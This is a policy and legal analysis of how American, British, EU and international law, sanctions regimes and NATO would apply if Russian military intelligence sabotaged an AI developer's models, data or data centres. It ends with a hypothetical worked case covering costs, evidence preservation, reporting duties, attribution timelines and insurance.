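Most of the laws that governments use against the GRU were written with banks, hospitals, elections and power grids in mind. Most would also cover a cyberattack that destroyed an AI company's models, because they protect all kinds of computers and data. They fit less well if the attacker tampers with a model through public data, burns down a building or only copies the model.

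An AI developer's most valuable assets are usually its models' weights, the billions of numbers, produced by training, that a model uses to compute its answers. A saboteur could erase the weights, or alter them so that the model works worse without obvious signs. They could also corrupt the training data, cut customers off from the service or set fire to the data centre.

### Damage under American criminal law

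The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act's damage offence, which prosecutors charged over NotPetya, covers damage done by transmitting "a program, information, code, or command". The Act defines damage as "any impairment to the integrity or availability" of a system, a program or the information on it. Erasing a model's weights or flooding the developer's servers with traffic would impair availability, and altering the weights would impair their integrity. The offence applies to "protected computers", which include machines abroad whose use affects American commerce, so an American company's data centre in Norway would be covered.

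The $5,000 loss needed for the ten-year maximum would be easy to prove. Loss includes the cost of restoring data and the revenue lost while a service is down. A company with good backups would probably spend more than $5,000 on investigators alone, and one without them could presumably count the cost of retraining the model. If the company supplies the military, prosecutors might instead rely on damage to a computer used for the government's national defence or security work. If security staff stop the attack in time, prosecutors can still charge an attempt.

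Finding a court would be easier than it was for the attacks on Ukraine. Several leading developers have their headquarters in San Francisco, so a grand jury there would be considering an attack on a local company. *Intentional Damage to a Protected Computer*, the Ninth Circuit's model instruction for juries in California and eight other western states, requires proof of intent beyond reasonable doubt. An officer who attacked a Ukrainian ministry and hit an AI company by accident could dispute intent, as the people accused of creating NotPetya could, but an officer who broke into the company and deleted its model weights could hardly do so.

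Corrupted training data is a harder case. If an officer breaks in and alters the data, he impairs its integrity and the Act covers him. But developers also collect huge amounts of text from the open web, and he could plant doctored pages there for the company's software to copy. It is not obvious whether the Act covers this. Prosecutors could argue that he caused a transmission of information that damaged the model. His lawyer could reply that the company chose to collect public pages, so nothing reached its computers without authorisation.

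Setting fire to a data centre involves no transmission, so prosecutors would need other laws. The federal arson statute covers buildings used in interstate commerce and carries five to 20 years. The terrorism financing law from the 2026 New York case might also apply, because one of the treaties it refers to covers incendiary attacks on an "infrastructure facility" intended to cause extensive destruction and major economic loss. The treaty gives water, energy and communications as examples. Prosecutors could fairly argue that a data centre serving the public qualifies, but their argument would be weaker for a building used only to train models.

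The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act also lets a victim sue for compensation within two years, but this is of little use against the GRU because foreign states are generally immune from such suits. In 2019 a federal judge dismissed the Democratic Party's lawsuit against Russia over the 2016 hacking on that ground.

### American sanctions

President Biden made President Obama's cyber sanctions order, Executive Order 13694, easier to use in January 2025, when his *Executive Order on Strengthening and Promoting Innovation in the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2025) rewrote its main section. The Treasury can now sanction people for hacking from abroad that is "reasonably likely to result in" a threat to national security, foreign policy or the economy, if the hacking also falls into one of six categories. Two of these concern critical infrastructure. Another covers "a disruption to the availability of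 a computer" and "compromising the integrity of the information stored" on it, regardless of who owns the computer.

The 2015 version covered only a "significant" loss of availability and had no general clause on integrity, so an officer who altered a model's weights might not have been covered. The new text drops the word "significant" for disruption but keeps it in a separate clause on people who gain or seek unauthorised access to computers, so the Congressional Research Service's *Changes to National Cyber Policy in the Trump Administration* is only partly right to describe the requirement that an event be "significant" as gone.

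President Trump narrowed the order in June 2025. The White House's *Sustaining Select Efforts To Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2025) replaced "any person" with "any foreign person", so the Treasury could not use the order against an American employee who deleted a model for the GRU, although prosecutors could still charge that employee.

The main doubt is whether the loss of one company's model threatens the United States. The Treasury makes that judgement, and the case would be stronger for a developer whose models run in thousands of businesses than for a start-up. The order also depends on a state of emergency that the president must renew every year. The most recent renewal is the White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026).

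If the attacker works for Russia, the Treasury has a simpler option in *Executive Order 14024* (2021), which covers "malicious cyber-enabled activities" on behalf of the Russian government or for its benefit. The order does not define that phrase, set a minimum level of damage or require a link to critical infrastructure. A separate clause on activities that undermine the security of the United States or its allies could cover arson.

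The same order lets the Treasury list Russian agencies and officials for their status alone, so it could list an attacker's commander without showing that he knew about the attack. The order also covers the spouses and adult children of many listed people. An officer's daughter who studies or works in the West may have more to lose there than he does. President Trump renewed the emergency behind this order too, in the White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Specified Harmful Foreign Activities* (2026).

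Congress used stronger wording in section 224 of CAATSA, its 2017 sanctions law, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Imposition of sanctions with respect to activities of the Russian Federation*. Under it, the president "shall" sanction anyone who knowingly carries out "significant activities undermining cybersecurity against any person" for Russia. These include "significant destructive malware attacks" and significant efforts to "degrade, disrupt, or destroy" a system or network. A program that erased a leading developer's model weights would plainly qualify.

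Section 224 does not clearly cover quiet tampering. The clause on copying, leaking or corrupting information applies only when the purpose is an influence operation or a significant misappropriation for commercial or financial gain. A GRU officer who altered the weights only to make an American model worse would have neither purpose. Government lawyers could argue that he had degraded a "system", or that the section's list of activities only gives examples.

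The president still decides whether anyone meets the test. If he finds that someone does, then to waive the sanctions he must certify to Congress that Russia has made significant efforts to reduce its intrusions, which would be embarrassing just after an attack. A president reluctant to impose sanctions would find it easier to make no finding.

CAATSA can also be used against the GRU's suppliers. Section 224 requires at least five penalties from a list for those who knowingly give material support to cyberattacks on behalf of the Russian government, and at least three for those who provide financial services. Section 231 requires at least five for anyone who knowingly makes a significant transaction with Russia's defence or intelligence sectors, and it names the GRU explicitly. Officials using Section 231 would not have to prove any link between the supplier and the attack on the AI company.

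Another provision of the U.S. Code covers "significant cyber-enabled activities" from abroad that pose a "significant threat". The Treasury would have little reason to use it instead of the two executive orders, which have less demanding requirements.

### Are AI developers critical infrastructure?

Governments designate some sectors as critical infrastructure because the country cannot function properly without them. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the United States recognises 16 such sectors and that AI is not among them. In August 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed adding AI companies, their models, their data centres and the chips they use. Terrence Kelly and Jessica Maksimov, who wrote the proposal, argue that a single attack could spread across several sectors because so many now rely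 on a handful of models.

Matt Hayden, a former Homeland Security official, told Johnson that the government would eventually cover at least the most advanced models, perhaps through the existing information technology sector. He said the space and cloud computing industries have made similar requests, and predicted that agencies would fight over which one would lead.

Industry groups were still lobbying for the designation in late November. Boguslaw (2026), in *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters*, reports that it would let companies and federal police exchange more information about American citizens. His sources expect it mainly to increase surveillance of the industry's critics. They are unnamed and his article is openly hostile to the industry, but the objection deserves an answer because a measure meant to stop foreign saboteurs could also affect people who protest outside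 data centres.

American data centres have a better claim than AI developers to count as critical infrastructure. The March 2026 cyber strategy lists them among the critical infrastructure sectors, beside energy and hospitals, though Davis Wright Tremaine notes that it does not mention mandatory security requirements. According to Sidley, the strategy also includes a promise to secure the "AI technology stack". But the strategy does not change the official list of sectors, so data centre operators would probably have to rely on the information technology sector for now.

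President Trump's AI orders of 2026 have relied largely on cooperation with companies. The order of 2 June created a voluntary framework for the most advanced models and prioritized enforcing cybercrime law, according to Greenberg Traurig's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026). In late September the White House announced an order on "super intelligence" and an accord with the industry. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Older, more general powers remain the obvious ones to use against the attackers.

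Britain made data centres part of its critical national infrastructure in September 2024, which gives their operators more government support in an emergency. It has not created a separate category for AI developers. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, proposed binding security duties for larger data centres.

The EU's NIS2 directive of 2022 lists cloud computing and data centre services as sectors of high criticality, but does not list AI developers. A developer that sells online access to its models might count as a cloud provider, though lawyers could dispute whether access to a model is access to shared computing resources. The directive's recitals exclude data centres that a company runs only for its own use, so a developer's private training site may not be covered.

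In all three places, the status mainly affects defence. American companies in a designated sector can get threat intelligence, security software and help after an attack, often for free. European companies covered by NIS2 must manage their risks and send authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident. Neither the American support nor the European duties create a crime or a sanction.

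Among the powers to punish an attacker, the two infrastructure clauses in Executive Order 13694 depend directly on critical infrastructure status. An unlisted AI company may still qualify under one of them, which covers harm to a computer that supports an organisation in a critical sector. A server running a model for a bank or a hospital could meet that description. The EU's cyber sanctions include critical infrastructure as one of several ways to meet their test. Section 224, Executive Order 14024, the American damage offence, and the British sanctions and sabotage offence do not require the status.

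### The EU's test and an American company

Suppose hackers in Moscow wipe the servers of a San Francisco company with customers in every EU country. The attack is external under Regulation 2019/796 because it comes from outside the EU. To be covered, it must also threaten the EU or a member state, for instance by affecting systems related to critical infrastructure, critical state functions or essential services in areas such as health, banking and digital infrastructure. A chatbot that Europeans use to draft emails would hardly count, but the same company's model might if hospitals or banks could not work properly without it.

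The Council must then show a significant effect. Several of the regulation's factors favour a listing, because a week-long outage could affect millions of people in 27 countries and cost their employers money. The regulation does not specify whose economic loss matters, so the Council could also cite the American company's own losses. But European customers' losses would be much better evidence that the attack threatened Europe.

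If the hackers instead destroyed a model that was still in training, no European service would fail, but the Council could use a clause that allows sanctions for attacks "against third States" where foreign policy requires them. An AI company is not a state, but the Council used this clause against Unit 74455 over the attacks on Ukraine's power grid, where the immediate victims were electricity companies. Sanctions over an attack on an American developer would require a broader reading of the clause, since most governments treat the power supply as a concern of the state and few yet see commercial models that way.

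The EU's hybrid regime, which requires no minimum level of damage, avoids most of these difficulties and could cover a burned data centre. But it does require a link to the Russian government, which might be hard to show if the arsonist was a teenager recruited online.

### British sanctions and the sabotage offence

British ministers would have the easiest case. Besides threats to a country's security or prosperity, their cyber regulations cover hacking that causes economic loss to those affected or harms their commercial interests. Erasing a developer's models would plainly do both, and the developer would not have to be British.

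Section 12 of the National Security Act 2023 makes it an offence to intentionally or recklessly damage an asset for a foreign power, for a purpose that the person knows, or ought to know, is "prejudicial to the safety or interests of the United Kingdom". Assets include electronic systems and information. Damage includes a temporary loss of access and a loss of reliability, so quiet tampering with a model's weights fits this definition better than section 224 of CAATSA. The offence also covers arson and can apply to acts committed abroad. The maximum sentence is life imprisonment.

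If the victim is American, prosecutors' main difficulty would be showing prejudice to British interests. They could point to British public bodies that use the model, or to servers in Britain. Otherwise, they would have to argue that harming an ally's AI industry also harms Britain, which a jury might not accept. They could instead use the Computer Misuse Act 1990, which since 2015 has included an offence of causing serious damage to the economy or national security of any country. The case must still have a significant link with the United Kingdom, such as a hacker or a computer there.

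The sabotage offence is more likely to lead to a trial when the saboteur is in Britain. Dylan Earl, who organised the 2024 arson of a London warehouse holding supplies for Ukraine, pleaded guilty to a separate offence under the 2023 Act of preparing for such acts. A person hired to burn a British data centre would face much the same law.

### Copying a model

Copying a developer's model does not impair the integrity or availability of the original, so it is not damage under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The Act has a separate offence of accessing a computer without authorisation and obtaining information. The maximum sentence for a first offence is five years if the information is worth more than $5,000 or the thief wants commercial gain, and otherwise usually one year. Stealing a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train therefore carries half the maximum sentence for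 wiping a clinic's computers. Prosecutors would probably add a charge under the Economic Espionage Act, which allows up to 15 years for stealing trade secrets to benefit a foreign government.

The sanctions rules make a similar distinction. The theft clauses in Executive Order 13694 and section 224 both require a purpose of "commercial or competitive advantage or private financial gain". If the GRU copied a model for military use, the Treasury might have to use the 13694 clause on unauthorised access, which has a higher threshold of a "significant threat". Executive Order 14024 has no such requirement. The EU counts theft of data or intellectual property as a form of interference with data. Britain has a separate offence of stealing trade secrets for a foreign power, with a maximum sentence of 14 years.

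A rival can copy a model without breaking in, through distillation. It sends the model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. If the rival has a valid account, it has probably broken the company's terms of use but not the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people do not violate the Act merely by misusing information they are entitled to obtain. Officials could try to sanction the rival under the order's theft clause, but they would have to treat answers the company supplied to a customer as misappropriated.

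Disputes over distillation are mainly commercial, and a new law against it would do little about a GRU officer who deletes a model's weights. If hackers copy a model and then erase the original, prosecutors could charge them for both the copying and the deletion.

### When an attack on a company wrongs a state

Criminal and sanctions laws apply to people and organisations. Under international law, a state can also hold Russia itself responsible, but only for breaching an obligation Russia owes to that state. A private company has no such claim, so its government would have to show that the attack violated the country's rights.

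Governments disagree about whether a cyber operation can itself violate a state's sovereignty. France and the Netherlands treat sovereignty as a rule that such an operation can break, and France says even an unauthorised intrusion with effects on French territory may be a breach. Jeremy Wright, Britain's attorney general, argued in 2018 that current international law contains no such specific rule for cyber operations. If France is right, a program that permanently disabled an AI company's servers would probably violate the victim state's sovereignty. Experts are more divided about an attack that deletes data but leaves the machines working, such as one that erases a model's weights.

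All these governments accept that states must not use coercion to intervene in each other's affairs. Suella Braverman, a later British attorney general, said in 2022 that this could include disrupting essential medical care, energy supplies, economic stability or elections. Destroying one company's product would not normally coerce a government. It might if the country's banks depended on the product, or if the GRU attached a demand, such as an end to arms deliveries to Ukraine.

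In 2015, government experts at the United Nations agreed on a voluntary norm that states should not intentionally damage critical infrastructure contrary to their obligations. Each country decides which of its infrastructure is critical, so if the United States designated AI developers as critical infrastructure in advance, Russia would find it harder to argue that it did not know the norm applied to them.

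Russia's use of proxies makes it harder to establish the state's legal responsibility. A state is normally responsible for private hackers only if they acted on its instructions or under its direction or control, and Hakmeh and colleagues conclude that this high threshold often lets Russia evade responsibility. In July 2026, the EEAS used almost the same legal phrase to describe Russia's network of criminals, activists and companies, but also included those acting "in support of its strategic objectives". Such support does not by itself make Russia responsible for an attack. Governments can still charge or sanction the hackers themselves.

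### Countermeasures

Much of what governments already do requires no proof that Russia broke international law. A state may generally expel diplomats, bar GRU officers from entering and stop its own companies from trading with those officers. International lawyers call these unfriendly but lawful acts retorsion.

A countermeasure is an act that would normally be illegal but a state may take because another state has wronged it. For example, the United States might disable GRU servers in Russia. The UN International Law Commission set out the usual conditions in 2001. The measure must aim to make Russia stop or repair the harm, not to punish Russia. It must be proportionate to the injury and reversible where possible, and it must not involve force. The injured state should normally ask Russia to comply before acting, though Britain does not accept that a state must always give notice.

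Wiping a company's servers may take minutes, so the attack may be over before investigators identify the GRU. The United States could still use countermeasures to press for compensation, but it would have to end them once Russia paid. If it had blamed the wrong country, the countermeasures would be unlawful. Under the British view that sovereignty is not a separate legal rule in cyberspace, a government has fewer grounds for complaint when Russia hacks a company, but it also needs less justification for entering Russian servers.

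Allies may not be free to take countermeasures on a victim's behalf. Estonia argues that countries that have not been attacked may do so, while France has said that the law does not allow it. Every ally could still impose its own sanctions or expel diplomats.

### NATO's Article 5

Under Article 5 of the NATO treaty, members treat an "armed attack" on one of them in Europe or North America as an attack on all. The allies have accepted since 2014 that a cyberattack could qualify, and since 2021 that a series of cyberattacks might qualify. They decide each case by consensus.

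Lawyers usually compare a cyberattack's scale and effects with those of an attack using conventional weapons. Deleting a model could cost billions of dollars without injuring anyone. NotPetya also cost billions and disrupted hospitals in a NATO country, but no ally invoked Article 5. Albania considered invoking it after Iran's attack on its government systems in 2022 but decided against it. The Dutch government has said that an operation with very serious financial or economic effects might amount to a use of force, though not every use of force is grave enough to be an armed attack.

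A physical attack would come closer to an armed attack under Article 5, especially if it killed people. Iranian drones have struck data centres owned by Amazon, Johnson reports. Article 5 also depends on location, and would not cover an American company's data centre in the Gulf. Even if all the allies agreed that an armed attack had taken place, each would take only "such action as it deems necessary", which could mean technical help. Under Article 4, any member that feels threatened can ask for consultations without claiming that an armed attack has happened.

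### The powers compared

| Power | Test | Likely result for a destroyed model | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| US damage offence | Intentional damage to a protected computer through a transmission | Covered | Training data poisoned through public web pages |
| Executive Order 13694 | Foreign hacking that threatens the US and disrupts a computer or alters its data | Covered | Whether the loss of a smaller company threatens the country |
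| Executive Order 14024 | Malicious cyber activity for the Russian government | Covered; also applies to officials who took no part | Proof that a proxy acted for Russia or to its benefit |
| CAATSA section 224 | Significant activity undermining cybersecurity on Russia's behalf | Covered if destructive malware erased it | Quiet tampering; the president must act first |
| EU cyber sanctions | Significant effect and an external threat to the EU or a member state | Covered if important European services fail | Models that nobody in Europe uses yet |
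| EU hybrid sanctions | Russian action that undermines security | Probably covered, as is arson | Attribution to the Russian government |
| UK cyber sanctions | Hacking that undermines a country's security or prosperity, or causes economic loss | Covered | Evidence linking a named person to the attack |
| UK sabotage offence | Damage for a foreign power and a purpose prejudicial to the UK | Covered if Britain has a clear stake | British interest in an American company |
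| Countermeasures | Breach of an obligation owed to the victim state | Possible | Disagreement over sovereignty and lost data |
| NATO Article 5 | Armed attack in Europe or North America | Unlikely without deaths or great physical damage | The allies' political judgement |

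## A worked case: responding to the sabotage of an AI developer

The following case is hypothetical. On 1 January 2027 a program deletes files across the network of an AI developer in San Francisco that sells its models to businesses in America and Europe. The company loses training data and saved versions of a model it is training. It also loses three weeks of computing, partly because it has to repeat work and partly because its machines stand idle. Customers cannot use its existing models for five days. Nobody is hurt. Within a week, investigators notice that the program resembles earlier work by Unit 74455.

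### What the attack costs

Most of the loss depends on how many chips the company was using and how much each cost per hour. The figures below are illustrative assumptions.

| Loss | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks (504 hours) of computing | $50 million (50,000 chips at $2 an hour) | $126 million (100,000 chips at $2.50) | $302 million (200,000 chips at $3) |
| Replacing training data | $5 million | $15 million | $50 million |
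| Investigating and rebuilding systems | $10 million | $20 million | $50 million |
| Sales lost for good: half of five days' sales | $5 million ($2 million a day) | $25 million ($10 million a day) | $100 million ($40 million a day) |
| Total | $70 million | $186 million | $502 million |

The central estimate is less than half of what NotPetya cost FedEx. The estimate would be much higher if the attackers had also reached the company's offline backups. If they had destroyed 90 days of training, repeating the computing alone would cost 100,000 × 2,160 × $2.50 = $540 million.

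The estimate leaves out customers' losses and the advantage rivals gain while the company catches up. The rivals' advantage might worry the company most, but it is very hard to price.

### The first days: saving the evidence

At this stage the company's executives make most of the decisions, including what to disconnect, when to call the FBI and how quickly to restore the service. The FBI would normally lead the criminal investigation, and CISA, the US cyber defence agency, could help with repairs.

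Engineers will want to wipe the damaged machines and start again, which would destroy much of the evidence. Operators at the second Polish heat plant erased records when they restored their damaged controllers. The company should copy the memory of a sample of affected machines before anyone switches them off, because that erases the memory. It also needs copies of the disks, the destructive program and the records of who logged in and who deleted what.

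Those records have to go back many months. ComplexDiscovery reports that CERT Polska traced suspicious activity at the first Polish heat plant to between March and July 2025, five to nine months before the attack. The investigators could not fully confirm that the same people were responsible for all of it. A company that deletes its login records after 90 days would have had none from that period to give them.

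An AI developer also has to find out whether the attackers altered any of the remaining files. It can do this if it has kept a hash of every saved model and data file somewhere the attackers could not reach. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file that changes if the file does. Hashes also help in court because, since 2017, federal evidence rules have let a qualified person certify a digital copy in writing, usually by showing that its hash matches the original's.

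The FBI will want the program, the addresses of the attackers' servers, the accounts they used and the time of each step. It seldom needs the model or customers' conversations. Other AI developers need the server addresses just as urgently, because the same officers may already be inside their networks.

The developer's accountants should also start recording losses on the first day. When the UK government blamed Russia for NotPetya, it put the cost across Europe only at "hundreds of millions of pounds". Officials need more precise figures for a sanctions file. Hughes Hubbard's *First Ever EU Economic Sanctions Adopted Following Cyber Attacks* notes that the EU's case against Unit 74455 cited inaccessible data at large companies, such as Merck and Auchan, and the resulting economic losses. Merck is American, so a US developer's invoices could be useful to EU officials too.

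### Whom the company has to tell

The company may have surprisingly few duties to report the attack in the United States.

| Recipient | Trigger | Deadline | Does it apply here? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA | A serious incident at a covered company | 72 hours, or 24 hours after paying a ransom | Not until the pending rule takes effect |
| Investors, through the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | A material incident at a listed company | Four business days after the company judges it material | Only if the company's shares are publicly traded |
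| California's Office of Emergency Services | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Probably not, because nobody was hurt |
| European data protection authorities | Loss of personal data that puts people at risk | 72 hours | Only if the lost files held such data |
| A national authority under the EU's NIS2 directive | A significant incident at a covered provider | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72, final report within a month of that notice | Only if the developer counts as a cloud provider |
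| The EU's AI Office | A serious cybersecurity breach involving an advanced model | Five days | Only if the developer has signed the EU's voluntary code of practice |

For now, only federal civilian agencies must report incidents to CISA, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). Congress ordered a wider reporting requirement in the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) of 2022. CISA missed the October 2025 deadline for the detailed rule, then missed later targets of May and September 2026. It sent the rule to the White House on 1 October, and Mascellino reported that it was still pending on 10 November.

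Even the finished rule might not cover the company. Covington's *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (2026) says the rule will apply to a broad range of companies in the 16 official critical infrastructure sectors, but that the final text could materially change its scope. AI is not one of the 16, so the developer would have to count as part of the information technology sector to be covered.

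The company can still report voluntarily, and it has good reason to. CISA can protect the report from disclosure. The form introduced on 9 November 2026 also records whether the incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or an insider, which should make it easier to link attacks.

CISA now has fewer people to read the answers. It has lost about 1,000 staff, or a third of the agency, since early 2025, according to *Trump's Cyber Strategy* (Fattahi, 2026). Some may soon be replaced, as Geller (2026) reported in September that hiring was close, in *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*.

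California's law on advanced AI was written mainly to address models that hurt people. It sets a 15-day deadline for reporting critical safety incidents, according to the text reproduced by CounselStack, but tampering with a model's weights or stealing them counts only if someone dies or is injured. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes the other categories, which include harm from a catastrophic risk and an injury caused by losing control of a model. Sabotage that deletes a model but hurts nobody fits none of these categories. The law also requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights, according to the National Law Review, so after the attack anyone could compare the company's promises with what happened.

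The rule for listed companies is stricter but less likely to last. Morrison Foerster's *Communicating with the SEC When Your Organization Suffers a Cybersecurity Incident* explains that a company must describe the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely impact. The US attorney general can approve a delay if publication would endanger national security or public safety. freewritings.law (2026) reports that five financial trade associations asked the SEC in April 2026 to rescind the rule or narrow it significantly.

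### The first months: waiting for governments

Earlier attacks give a rough idea of how long the company would wait for an official response. The last column applies each interval to the hypothetical attack.

| Attack | Response | Date | Days after the attack | Same interval from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, 27 June 2017 | British attribution | 15 February 2018 | 233 | August 2027 |
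| | US sanctions | 15 March 2018 | 261 | September 2027 |
| | EU sanctions | 30 July 2020 | 1,129 | February 2030 |
| | US charges unsealed | 19 October 2020 | 1,210 | April 2030 |
| Georgian websites, 28 October 2019 | British attribution | 20 February 2020 | 115 | April 2027 |
| Polish energy sites, 29 December 2025 | British and EU attribution | 13 July 2026 | 196 | July 2027 |

Tripwire's *UK Government Publicly Attributes NotPetya Outbreak to Russia* gives the first two dates for NotPetya, and OFAC (2018) and EEAS's *EU imposes first ever cyber sanctions to protect itself from cyber-attacks* (2020) give the dates of the sanctions.

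Three attacks are a small sample, and some of these intervals probably overstate how long a future response would take. The EU first had to adopt a cyber sanctions law, and it listed Unit 74455 about 14 months after doing so. But its WhisperGate listings were slow even with the law in place.

Governments can also respond much faster when they want to. In February 2022, just before the invasion of Ukraine, the United States and Britain took about three days to blame the GRU for flooding Ukrainian banks' websites with traffic. The attack on Sony Pictures is a closer parallel to the sabotage of an AI developer, because hackers destroyed data at a company in California. The United States attributed that attack and imposed sanctions within two months, but prosecutors did not announce charges for almost four years.

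So a reasonable guess for the AI company is an attribution within two to eight months and American sanctions within a year. Charges and EU sanctions might take one to four years. The early resemblance to Unit 74455's work should not by itself speed this up, given how long specialists disagreed about which Russian service had attacked Poland.

AI development moves faster than that. In 2025 Anthropic released three successive versions of Opus, its most powerful Claude model at the time, in 186 days, less time than Britain took to blame Russia for the Polish attack. The 1,129 days the EU took would stretch from the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 to the first days of 2026. By the time ministers sanctioned anyone, the company would long since have retrained the lost model or abandoned it. A late penalty might still discourage the next attack, but it could not restore the company's place in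 the market, as a backup and access to spare chips could.

### What governments could announce

The White House, advised by the intelligence agencies and the FBI, would decide whether to blame Russia publicly. It would probably ask Britain and other allies to join. The EU's High Representative can make a statement for the whole bloc only if the member states agree.

Sanctioning the GRU or Unit 74455 again would achieve very little, so a useful listing would have to name someone new. In the first months, investigators are more likely to know which firm rented out a server, and how the customer paid, than which officer typed the commands. That evidence is better suited to sanctioning suppliers, who also have more to lose than the officers do.

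Governments can publish a technical warning within days and expel Russian diplomats at any time. If the attackers worked through hijacked routers, the FBI could ask a judge for permission to remove the malware from them. A court first authorised action against the Cyclops Blink network 23 days after the public warning about it. Prosecutors would need much longer to bring charges, for the same reasons that delayed the NotPetya case.

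### How attribution can cost the victim money

Suppose the company has $100 million of insurance against cyberattacks and loses $186 million, the central estimate. It would bear $86 million itself if the insurer paid in full, and the whole loss if the insurer refused. An official statement that Russia was responsible could help the insurer refuse.

After NotPetya, the drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion under property policies that covered all risks except those they specifically excluded. Its insurers argued that the exclusion for warlike action applied, but a New Jersey appeals court rejected that argument in May 2023. The judges read the exclusion as requiring some connection to military action, and thought that malware sent to customers of an accounting program was too far removed from it. The parties settled in January 2024 on undisclosed terms.

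ComplexDiscovery warns that the ruling has limited value for newer cyber policies because insurers have rewritten them. Lloyd's of London, a large insurance market, required specified standalone cyber policies starting or renewing from 31 March 2023 to include an exclusion for state-backed attacks. The exclusion had to cover at least those attacks that significantly impair a state's ability to function or its security capabilities.

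A five-day outage at one AI company would probably not meet that description, but some model clauses written for the London market go further and exclude any loss from a state's cyber operation. If the company has spent years telling officials that hospitals, banks and the armed forces depend on its AI models, the insurer's lawyers will cite those statements to argue that the outage does meet the description. Official status as critical infrastructure would also support that argument.

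Under some of these clauses, the main evidence is whether the government of the country where the damaged computers are located has blamed another state. For servers in California, a British or EU statement would therefore count for less than one from the US government. Some of the model clauses published in 2021 also let the insurer withhold payment until the host country's government decides whether to blame another state. After NotPetya, the wait would have been nearly eight months.

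A company in this position may prefer its government to say nothing. But its insurer may still be able to refuse payment by relying on other evidence, including the private investigators' reports. Concern about the insurance claim would also be a poor reason to withhold information from the FBI, since other developers may be attacked next. The company would do better to address the problem before an attack, when it can still negotiate the wording of its policy or buy a different one.

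### Why the company can't sue Russia

The Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976 protects foreign states from lawsuits in American courts unless one of its exceptions applies, and none fits this case well.

One exception to foreign sovereign immunity covers commercial activity, but deleting a rival country's AI model is not a commercial transaction, even if it has commercial effects. Another covers damage to property in the United States caused by a wrongful act, but courts have generally required the entire wrong to take place there, and an officer working from Moscow commits part of it in Russia. A federal appeals court applied this reasoning in 2017 to a lawsuit by a Maryland man who accused Ethiopia of infecting his computer with spyware. The terrorism exceptions were written for killings and injuries, and this sabotage caused neither.

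Even a company that won would struggle to collect, since the Act also protects much of a foreign state's property from seizure. Suing individual officers avoids part of the problem, but they may claim immunity for official acts and probably have nothing in America to seize. Fattahi reports that in March 2026 President Trump ordered work on a programme to return seized money to victims of cybercrime. That may help fraud victims, but not a developer whose model was deleted, because the saboteur took no money that could be returned.

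The company itself is much easier to sue. Customers could sue over the outage, and shareholders could allege that the company exaggerated its security. Plaintiffs may also obtain its investigators' findings. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank Capital One to give customers who were suing it an outside firm's report on a data breach. ComplexDiscovery recommends that companies expecting a dispute keep the official advisories they relied on, their own analyses and records of their decisions.

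### What each side would advise

Supporters of criminal charges, sanctions and public attribution would advise the company to cooperate from the first day and press for a detailed public case. Carlin would want the government to combine its measures, and the RUSI taskforce would want it to act soon. Nguyen would hold back some of the sanctions.

Critics would tell the company not to expect much from these measures. Goldsmith would ask what officials intended to do after the press conference. Machtiger's narrower 2022 rule would still allow charges, because the officers went beyond spying and destroyed a private American company's data. If the GRU had only copied the model for military use, his rule would probably leave the matter to diplomats and intelligence services.

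Supporters of disruption would most want the server addresses, within hours, so that internet companies could block the servers and the FBI could look for hijacked routers. Hakmeh and colleagues would add simultaneous sanctions on the hosting firm and whoever handled its payments. The company should not break into the attackers' servers itself, because the March 2026 strategy leaves open who would be liable if that went wrong.

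Disruption and prosecution can conflict. An investigator may want to leave a server running to see who logs in, while another AI company needs it shut down. After a destructive attack, shutting it down should usually take priority, because the GRU officers already know that their victim has noticed them. A few days of watching might still be worthwhile if it revealed other companies whose networks they had entered.

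The approaches differ little on what the company itself should do. Each depends on the evidence that its engineers save in the first week, and each is easier if the company warns its competitors. Their supporters could probably also agree on how to treat a freelancer whom the officers paid to rent the server. Machtiger would charge him, Carlin would make an example of him, and supporters of disruption would welcome the end of his business. Prosecutors should keep that indictment sealed, since he may one day travel to a country where he could be arrested, such as Thailand.
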